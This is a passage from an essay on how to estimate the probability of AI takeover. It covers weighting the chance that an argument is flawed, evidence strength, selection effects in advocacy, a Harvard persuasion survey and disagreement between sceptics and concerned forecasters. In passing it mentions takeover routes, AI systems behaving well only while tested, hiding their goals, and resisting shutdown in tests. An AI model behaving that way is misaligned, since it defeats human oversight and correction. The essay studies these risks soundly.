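P(X) = P(S) × P(X | S) + P(not-S) × P(X | not-S)

Multiplying gives the right answer if X can't happen without S, because the last term is then zero. But if X could easily happen without S, leaving out that term makes X look less likely than it is.

Soares often describes an AI system winning with microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system could build such machines, that takeover is 40% likely if it can, and that takeover is 15% likely if it can't. The total chance of takeover is 12% + 10.5% = 22.5%. A reader who treats the machines as a necessary step would count only the 12%, and a reader who became certain that the machines are impossible should lower the estimate to 15%, not zero. Soares also lists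 other means he thinks would be enough, including biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Carlsmith thinks takeover stories are harder to tell without such advanced technology, which is a reason to lower the 15%.

It is less clear that the argument depends on deception. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument with slightly different claims, includes the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system would need something like this knowledge to behave well only while people are testing it. But Carlsmith thinks dangerous systems could come into use without deceiving anyone. Companies might overestimate how well they can control a very profitable system, or release one they know is risky because a competitor is about to do the same. Evidence that AI systems can't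 tell tests from real use would therefore make one route to takeover less likely without ruling out the others.

By the same test, most of Carlsmith's premises are needed. A takeover requires systems capable of it, and it is hard to imagine one that does less than $1 trillion of damage. His second premise is closer to a detail, because even without strong incentives, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith considered adding one or two percentage points for catastrophes of the same kind that don't fit all six premises. He told Soares that he didn't think such cases made up anywhere near half of the total risk. If he is right, leaving them out lowered his estimate by less than half.

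A short list of premises can also leave out steps the argument needs. "AI will become very powerful, so it will take over" has only one stated premise, but it also assumes that the systems will have unintended goals, that people will use them anyway, and that nobody will manage to correct them.

When several steps depend on a common cause, it helps to make that cause its own step. In the Trump example, the forecaster would first estimate how likely Trump was to be a strong candidate, then estimate his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't. Carlsmith looked for similar causes in the argument about AI and suggested a sudden rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence among the institutions that would have to respond, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He thought the difficulty of alignment was otherwise mostly unrelated to how soon powerful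 AI arrives. This is a reason to expect the conditional probabilities in his chain to rise less steeply than Trump's did.

### The chance that the whole argument is mistaken

A person could judge every step carefully and still be using a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

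P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

A person's overall probability of the catastrophe is a weighted average of the argument's probability and a fallback probability, which is the one they would give if they learned that the argument was unsound. The argument's probability is weighted by how likely they think the argument is to be sound, and the fallback by how likely they think it is to be unsound.

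Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. The true risk is then about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

For most arguments, one in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws must be higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*,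 about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument about machines that don't exist yet presumably deserves less trust than work like this, which other people can check against data or repeat.

The formula lowers confident alarm and raises confident dismissal. Suppose someone has an argument that makes AI takeover 99% likely. They trust it at 80%, and would think takeover 20% likely without it. Their credence should be

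0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 20% = 83.2%

Now suppose a sceptic has an argument that makes takeover only 0.1% likely, trusts it at 90%, and would think takeover 5% likely without it. The sceptic's credence should be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The sceptic's figure is still low, but about six times the figure from the argument. Both fallbacks stay the same throughout the table, and only the trust varies.

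| Trust in the argument | Argument gives 99%, fallback 20% | Argument gives 0.1%, fallback 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.2% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 0.59% |
| 80% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 2.6% |

A person's fallback is the probability of takeover they would give if the argument were unsound. Someone with a 20% fallback must be at least 94% confident that an argument is sound to go above 95%, even if the argument implies that takeover is certain. A sceptic with a 5% fallback needs even more confidence to go below 0.01%. Even if the argument implies that takeover is impossible, they must think there is less than a 0.2% chance that it is unsound.

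Ord and colleagues accept that the possibility of a flaw in an argument shouldn't move a moderate estimate in either direction, because the flaw might make the true risk higher or lower. But when an argument gives an extremely low figure, almost any other figure would be higher, so the possibility of a flaw should raise the estimate. For the same reason, it should lower an extremely high one. Carlsmith's 5% is moderate and moves only to about 6% with 80% trust in his argument and the fallback of 8.9% that came from mixing the record of technology with the comparison to other species.

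### Estimating trust and the fallback

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can go wrong into three. The background theory might be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case might be, or the calculations might contain a slip. If slips are unrelated to the quality of the theory and model, the probability that all three are good enough is

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Someone who gives these 90%, 90% and 99% should trust the argument at about 80%.

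The calculations in arguments about AI takeover are usually short, and readers can catch mistakes in them, as with Zoellner's step from 13% to 30%. Mistakes in the underlying theory are a bigger worry. Carlsmith told Soares that he sees some chance that the whole picture of AI systems as roughly rational agents is misguided. If it is, several of his premises could be wrong for the same reason, and changing them one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

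A mathematically correct theorem can still be a poor guide to AI systems if the agents it describes differ from those systems in some important way. Some researchers have proved theorems meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Trust in the whole argument should allow for mistakes that nobody has pointed out yet, while known objections should lower the probability of the steps they affect. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, starting with the claim that such systems would probably be goal-directed. A reader convinced by an objection to that claim should lower the probability of goal-directed systems. Also lowering trust in the whole argument for the same reason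 would count the objection twice. Adjusting Carlsmith's figure carries a similar risk, since he says he had already tried to include a general suspicion of such specific pictures of the future.

The fallback is usually close to the person's starting probability, adjusted for any other arguments they accept. If the starting probability is uncertain, the person can try a few values. For the argument that gives 99%, with 80% trust, fallbacks of 1%, 20% and 50% give final probabilities of 79%, 83% and 89%. The level of trust matters more here than the fallback. For the sceptic's argument, with 90% trust, fallbacks of 1%, 5% and 20% give 0.19%, 0.59% and 2.1%, so the fallback matters a great deal.

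A second argument can reduce the effect of hidden mistakes if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the sceptic finds another argument that also gives 0.1% and has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are unsound. If takeover is 0.1% likely when at least one is sound, the sceptic's credence falls from 0.59% to 0.15%. A second argument based on the same theory as the first would help much less.

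### When extreme credences are reasonable

People often hold extreme credences, and most of these are right. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Before he introduces himself, the odds that a stranger has his name are at most 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, most listeners would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence says "Mark Xu". Hearing two words has raised their odds by a factor of 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence. Going from a 1% credence in AI takeover to 99.9% takes only 16.6 bits.

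Xu is right that a large likelihood ratio isn't suspicious in itself. He also suspects that people who apply Bayes' rule explicitly end up with credences that are too moderate. This agrees with what Augenblick and colleagues found for strong evidence.

When Mark Xu says his name is "Mark Xu", that is strong evidence, because someone with a different name would almost never say so. The parody *Weak Evidence is Common* gives an example of weak evidence, in which someone asks the writer whether he is evil and he says no. An evil person would probably say no too, so if the odds that he is evil start at 1 to 10, his answer might at best lower them to about 1 to 20, which is one bit of evidence. An AI system's assurance that it has no wish for power is the same kind of evidence, because a system hiding such a wish would say the same thing.

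In the discussion under Xu's essay, Marcello Herreshoff adds that everyday evidence often makes a wildly improbable claim plausible, but less often makes a plausible claim nearly certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of someone else's licence. Someone who checks a stranger's licence can then be 99.9% sure of the stranger's name, but inspecting the licence more closely can't make them any surer, because a perfect forgery looks the same as a real licence.

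To justify a credence in takeover near 0% or 100%, people would likewise need evidence that strongly distinguishes a future with takeover from one without it. Suppose researchers invent a way to read an AI system's goals. Colleagues train each of 20 systems to have one of two goals, chosen by coin toss, and the method identifies all 20 correctly. Guessing would do this about once in a million attempts, so the result gives 20 bits of evidence that the method works on such systems rather than guessing. But there might be a 10% chance that a method that works on these systems would fail on much more capable ones, which might be able to hide their goals. In that case, more successes on the original kind of system could not raise confidence above 90% that the method works on the more capable ones. The researchers would have to test it on systems close to the ones they are worried about.

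Evidence for takeover has the same limit. A system resisting shutdown in a test is only limited evidence, because we would expect some systems to do so even if developers were going to fix the problem, and the test's design might have encouraged it. The evidence would be much stronger if increasingly capable systems kept developing unintended goals under every training method researchers tried, and each repair failed on the next system. It would be surprising for that to continue for long if humans were going to keep control.

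Even that would mostly settle only one of Carlsmith's premises. If his third premise became certain and nothing else changed, the product of his probabilities would rise only from 5% to 13%. The same failures should also make people less hopeful about correcting dangerous systems later, so the product would rise further. How much further depends on whether people are also failing to contain the systems already in use, because someone who agrees with the superforecasters would still expect containment to succeed.

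A commenter responding to Soares's comments saw many worrying signs about the goals that training will produce, but no decisive argument that training will strongly tend to produce dangerous goals in the systems companies will actually build. He thought claims about how systems of an unknown design must behave could not justify confidence in either direction. A sceptic who is sure that engineers will notice and fix every dangerous goal is also making such a claim.

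## Correcting for how arguments are selected and presented

Most people hear the arguments about AI takeover from someone who already has a view and has chosen which points to mention. Even if every point is true, listeners should usually change their confidence less than if the same points had come from someone who had looked for arguments on both sides.

### Why an advocate's points count for less

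In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares two people writing about two closed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them together, and writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. A hired arguer first writes a conclusion favouring the box whose owner paid more, then fills the page with signs that support it. The inquirer's number is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have changed it, while the arguer's conclusion is evidence only about who paid more.

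The signs the arguer lists are a harder case, because they can be real evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses a coin example to explain the problem. The coin lands on one side twice as often as the other, and the favoured side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone tosses it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on how the speaker decided what to report.

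| How the speaker decided what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chose those three tosses before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

If a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails by two to one, and a speaker who has seen ten tosses reports three heads, the strength of the evidence depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker chose which three tosses to report before seeing them, each head is one bit of evidence, and the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. An advocate for heads who always looks for three heads to report will nearly always find them if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails, so the report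 has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

That is still more than 1. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that for many false claims, even a clever arguer can't make a convincing case. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that listeners imagine the case the same advocate would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. They should become more confident if the real case is better than that, and less confident if it is worse. A weak argument for a claim can therefore reasonably lower a listener's confidence in it, as Gwern also argues in *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*. Yudkowsky added that a listener's credence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out further points.

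Knowing that a speaker is one-sided doesn't justify ignoring them. Yudkowsky warns that people can use one-sidedness as an excuse to dismiss any evidence they dislike. Someone annoyed by an argument that takeover is likely has probably followed the debate and knows the best arguments for continued human control, so they have no reason to assume the speaker is hiding better ones. People who are new to the subject and have heard only one side should discount its arguments the most. Hearing an advocate for each side helps a lot, though Yudkowsky thinks it works less well for questions with more than two possible answers.

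### When one side has searched ten times as hard

Suppose that people worried about takeover have made 100 serious attempts to find a good argument, and sceptics have made 10. Suppose also that, if humans are going to keep control, each attempt is equally likely to have produced the best argument. The worried side would then have a 100/110, or 91%, chance of having the best argument, even though the evidence doesn't favour that side. Learning that it does have the best argument can therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1, which would raise someone's probability of takeover from 13% to 14%. If both sides had made 10 attempts, the limit would be 2. These limits apply only to learning which side has the best argument. A reader who checks that argument in detail may find that it is much stronger evidence.

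Unequal effort also distorts the number of arguments on each side. Suppose each side has 40 equally good arguments to find, and a year of work has a 10% chance of finding any one of them. If the sceptics work for one year and the worried side works for ten, the sceptics find four arguments and the worried side finds 26, or 65% of its total (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader who gives each argument a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and assumes that none overlap would go from 13% to 55%, although the full set of 80 would leave them at 13%.

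Dividing each side's count by the share of its arguments found so far gives 40 arguments for both. In practice, nobody knows the shares, and small counts make the correction imprecise. A side that has found four arguments at a 10% rate might easily have 15 to 90 in total. Allowing for unequal effort should therefore make the reader less sure about the balance of arguments, but it doesn't show that the missing arguments for safety are good.

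People also filter evidence for themselves. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models people who ignore weak evidence because their attention is limited. Ignoring weak evidence favours theories whose supporting evidence is rare but strong and whose opposing evidence is frequent but weak. AI takeover may be such a theory, because the news reports alarming incidents but not ordinary days.

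Suppose, using invented numbers, that alarming incidents happen on 2% of days if AI is going to take over and on 1% if it isn't. If humans are going to keep control, 300 days will include about three incidents. Each incident doubles the odds of takeover, so someone who counts only these memorable days will multiply their odds by 8. But each of the 297 quiet days multiplies the odds by 98/99, and including them brings the overall multiplier down to about 0.4, so the full record is mild evidence against takeover. In Compte's model, people who know how their evidence was filtered avoid this mistake.

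### Sempere's distrust of high estimates

Nuño Sempere argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that selection affects the case for doom, because a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AGI is dangerous and no community has put as much effort into counterarguments. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, puts the probability of doom at around 10% and thinks that 70% or 80% within our lifetimes is "probably just incorrect".

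He quotes a discussion in which a Samotsvety member compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than arguing against it, so its defenders have a reply to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will work on something else rather than spend years explaining why. If such skeptics did spend years on it, their arguments might be much more competitive. The same member concedes that defenders of evolution had a similar advantage over creationists and were right. The comparison is therefore a reason to give less weight to the fact that a side wins the arguments, but it doesn't show that the side is wrong.

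People can also drop out partway through an argument. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this can mislead those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it. About 410 people reach the last step, and 328 of them accept it. Believers can then truthfully say that 80% of the people who heard the whole argument agree with them, although only a third of those who started do. They can also say that most people who considered any particular sceptic's objection rejected it. This would happen whether or not the conclusion was true. Trammell's model would also produce an experience that Sempere has heard people who are very worried about AI describe, in which each newcomer disagrees for a different reason and they have to persuade people one at a time.

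Sempere's second reason is social pressure. He has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects that leaders there treat high estimates as the rational ones. He took part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and thinks that separating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. An instructor told him that the camp has since tried to reduce this effect. People who move to the Bay Area may also become more worried because they meet colleagues who know more about AI. But if they would become more worried there whether or not the risk is high, their change of mind is weak evidence that it is high.

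His third reason is that the argument chains together imprecise concepts. He says that many of the early arguments he absorbed were about imagined machines that don't much resemble today's AI systems, and he isn't sure which of the worries still apply. He agrees that an arbitrarily intelligent machine would be very dangerous, but doubts that much follows from this about specific dangers in the near future. He compares this to the argument that a tax on land value doesn't distort anyone's decisions, because nobody can make more land. Someone has to measure the land's value, which can introduce problems even though the argument sounds airtight.

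Sempere also lists weaknesses in his own case. Putting a gut feeling into words can lead a person to invent reasons for it. He mixes controversial points with obvious ones. Much of the essay reacts to a worldview that he encountered between 2016 and 2019 and only partly digested, and that perhaps nobody holds now. He also wonders whether he has made himself unable to update on other people's arguments about AI itself. The last weakness seems the most serious, because someone could cite selection effects to discount every future argument for takeover risk, however good.

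His reasons support lowering a very high estimate toward the reader's starting probability, but not below it, so they don't strengthen the case for near-zero risk.

### Motives among the worried and the sceptical

Critics often explain belief in doom by the believer's motives. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the charge that people invent AI doom because they psychologically need something like a god or a demon. The blogger segyges, recommending another critic's essay, writes that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. There are also more ordinary motives, since someone who has built a career on the danger would lose a lot by deciding it was small, and writers can make money from alarming books.

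Sceptics' motives for giving low estimates are at least as strong as other people's motives for giving high ones. Investors in AI companies, and the many employees who own shares, make more money if governments let those companies build quickly. An engineer who enjoys the work would, on accepting that the risk is high, have to consider whether that work could help to kill people. For everyone else, a low estimate is comfortable because it lets them keep their plans for their career, savings and children. People in universities and government may also state a lower number than they believe, to avoid sounding strange.

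A motive matters because it makes a person more likely to say something even if it is false. Suppose an executive would say "we can keep these systems under control" with 98% probability if it were true, and 90% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.09, so the statement is very weak evidence that the systems can be controlled, but it is not evidence of danger. A warning from the same executive could be stronger evidence because it might lead to costly regulation, though how much stronger depends on whether talk of a very powerful product also attracts investors.

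People tend to study AI risk because it already worries them, and people who think AI might end the world are less likely to take a job building it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as one reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. Worried people sometimes say that those who have studied AI risk longest are the most concerned, and sceptics say that the engineers who build AI are much calmer. Selection affects both groups, so anyone who discounts one for this reason should discount the other too.

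It is harder to tell whether a particular person is reasoning from a motive, since refusing to change their mind doesn't prove it. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) shows that two people who follow Bayes' rule can also move apart if they start with different views and see one inconclusive observation, although with enough similar evidence they will on average converge. The paper goes too far in concluding that this kind of confirmation bias can't be considered irrational, because showing that sound reasoning could produce a pattern doesn't show that it did. Asking the person what evidence would change their mind is more informative than watching whether they change it.

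### An hour of persuasion at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In anonymous surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment if AI development goes largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

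About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. The effect was largest among people who had heard little about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change |
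|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Going from 50.5% to 56.9% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, or roughly 0.4 bits. The same ratio would move someone from 13% to 16%. Newcomers started from about the same level as everyone else, so their 12-point shift corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6. On average, the audience treated an hour of argument as weak evidence. These figures are rough, because someone who moved from 42% to 58% would have given the same answer both times.

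Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 from the survey answers, favoring the explanation that attendees were more likely to move up than down over the explanation that both were equally likely. This is strong evidence that people became more worried during the event, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

The attendees had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and their estimates were high before it began. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't persuade them. Those who stayed might have felt some pressure to agree. The speaker had also co-written both the book and the study. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, but ten people are far too few to show that expertise protects against persuasion. The study also had no comparison group. If a sceptic gave a talk to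 a similar audience and newcomers lowered their estimates by 12 points, that would suggest that newcomers mostly adopt the view of whoever they heard last.

Attendees' mean confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that attendees were updating their beliefs. The attendees probably were, but their greater confidence doesn't show that they updated soundly, because a persuasive talk for a false conclusion would also make people feel more confident. A one-sided case can feel clearer because it leaves things out. *Differential Bias* (2022) describes research in which customers typically found one-sided product reviews more helpful than two-sided ones.

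Confidence rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 points. The top of the scale was a "firm, unchangeable view", so the question partly measured how resilient people thought their estimates were. Most newcomers had changed their estimates within about an hour, which was good evidence that they were easy to move. Newcomers might still have been right to feel surer if they had learned a lot about both sides. But if talks like this one reliably raise people's estimates, then by conservation of expected evidence, people who know this should either raise their estimates before attending or discount what they hear.

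### Refusing to be moved

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019, first published 2013), defends ignoring persuasive speakers in some cases. When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and thought it was obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, and the replies to the rebuttals, and each seemed just as obviously correct. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

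If false arguments sound as convincing to someone as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Alexander is right that they should stick with their prior. He applies this policy mainly to fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. To find out whether it suits them for AI takeover, a reader can repeat his test by reading the best case they can find for near-certain takeover and then the best case for near-zero risk. If each seems unanswerable until they read the other, they should give little weight to the feeling of being convinced.

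But the policy can't lead a reader to a confident view. Alexander could fall back on professors who mostly agreed, whereas the AI Impacts surveys found no such agreement among AI researchers. Alexander also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a crank's argument was right, which is more than his reasoning supports. If one in twenty of the surprising arguments that someone failed to refute later proved correct, they should give the next one about a 5% chance of being correct. People who are nearly certain of takeover can't use the policy only against sceptics' arguments. If they can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones, they also have to give up the arguments that made them nearly certain.

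People who refuse to be persuaded by arguments risk dismissing correct ones, even when their refusal is reasonable. Alexander thinks that people who take every argument seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. If everyone else ignored them, a true warning about AI would fail along with the false ones. Doctors have a better option, which is to ignore most exciting new studies and wait for organisations to review them all together. That works less well for AI takeover, because many of the arguments are about systems that nobody has built yet.

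## Weighing disagreement among informed people

Someone who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones can still look at what other informed people conclude. Suppose one person puts the probability of AI takeover at 90%, and a friend who is just as intelligent, honest and well read puts it at 1%. Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers, and disagree about how much each should revise their estimate.

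### Moving toward a peer or holding firm

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends at a restaurant each work out an equal share of the bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own figure and regard the two figures as about equally likely.

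Adam Elga reaches the same conclusion from a question people can ask in advance: if my friend and I disagreed about this, how likely is it that I would be right? With a peer the answer is 50%, and actually disagreeing is no reason to raise it. Elga adds that someone who always favoured their own answer would soon believe they had won many disputes, and could then conclude that they were the better judge without checking any of the answers.

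Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. If the share really is $43, the friend who said $45 made a mistake and has more reason to change their answer. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but thinks people should add it to the evidence they already had rather than let it replace that evidence. He also points out that if splitting the difference were always right, two people who had both reasoned badly could become reasonable just by comparing answers.

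On Kelly's view, if the arguments about AI support a credence of 5%, the person at 90% should move a long way and the person at 1% only a little. But each of them thinks the arguments support their own number, and a person who has made a mistake usually feels the same as one who hasn't. Kelly is probably right that the two aren't equally reasonable, but that doesn't help them find out which of them should move more. The friends in the restaurant can settle their disagreement with a calculator, but there is no similar way to check an estimate of AI takeover risk.

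Elga doesn't apply his rule to every dispute. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already has reasons to think the other a poor judge of the subject and needn't count them as a peer. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% are in a similar position, because they probably also disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive and what training does to a system's goals. But people on either side could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them enough. Comparing track records on other questions is fairer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives neither group an easy reason to discount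 the other.

### Two ways to split the difference

Two people who decide to meet in the middle still have to decide where the middle is. Averaging 90% and 1% gives 45.5%. They could instead average the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying their odds together and taking the square root:

combined odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

One person's odds are 9 to 1 and the other's are 1 to 99. The product of these odds is 1/11, and its square root is about 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. In bits, the first person's odds are 3.2 above even, the second's are 6.6 below, and the midpoint is 1.7 below.

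| The two credences | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 1% | 45.5% | 23.2% |
| 90% and 0.01% | 45.0% | 2.9% |
| 10% and 99.99% | 55.0% | 97.1% |

Averaging probabilities gives almost the same result whether a sceptic says 1% or 0.01%, although the odds differ by a factor of about a hundred. Averaging log-odds counts that difference in full, so more extreme views have more influence on the result.

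Whether to average two people's probabilities or their log-odds depends on why they disagree. Suppose one puts the risk at 90% and the other at 1%. If a listener thinks one of them has the right picture of AI, and that each is equally likely to be right, the listener's credence should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1% = 45.5%. If both are reading the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some random amount, averaging log-odds is more sensible, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The first case seems closer to the disagreement about AI takeover, since someone who thinks of AI as a tool and someone who thinks of it as a rival species aren't making small errors around a shared estimate. But if a sceptic really has strong evidence for 0.01%, a simple average of the probabilities ignores it.

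### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, who had all put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this "concerned" group. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the study can't show how common either view is.

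The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them attended three question sessions with people who work on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent course on the sceptics' arguments, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned people could.

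Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to start before 2100 and keep either world economic output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than AI takeover. It wouldn't count a case where AI systems took permanent control but left a billion people alive in a working economy. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to expect takeover instead of catastrophe, a change that brought them little closer to the sceptics on takeover risk.

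| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
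| A severe bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A severe bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one severe bad outcome within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

If both groups had given each other equal weight, they would have met at about 13% by averaging their starting medians, or at 1.8% by averaging log-odds. Neither group moved that far. The concerned group's median odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, about 0.4 bits, and some of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics. Six of its 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had reacted to the release of GPT-4 more seriously than they expected. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they didn't clearly move toward the other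 group.

The individual answers show a weakness of averaging log-odds. One concerned participant gave 30% and one sceptic gave one in a billion. Their average probability is 15%, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.002%. If the sceptic had said one in ten million instead, the second figure would have been ten times higher, and it is hard to believe that anyone can judge such small probabilities of AI risk to within a factor of 100. The choice of method hardly matters when forecasts are close together. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined one pair's forecasts of 15% and 31.5% for a different question, averaging log-odds gave 22.2% and a simple average gave 23.3%.

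### Four explanations for the gap

The collaboration gives moderate evidence that sceptics understood the arguments for AI risk, which some readers of the earlier tournament had doubted. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and each described the other's case largely as the other did. Both groups said, for example, that the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. But people can list an argument without grasping why someone finds it convincing, and a few participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

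The groups' disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from different expectations about the near future. If it did, events by 2030 should bring their views closer, but the answer to the best question they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups' longer-term forecasts explained more of their disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and they gave similar probabilities to something going badly wrong within a thousand years. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The sceptics mostly expected trouble later. They thought that AI would take a long time to gain power in the physical world, that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance,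 while the concerned group gave it 4%.

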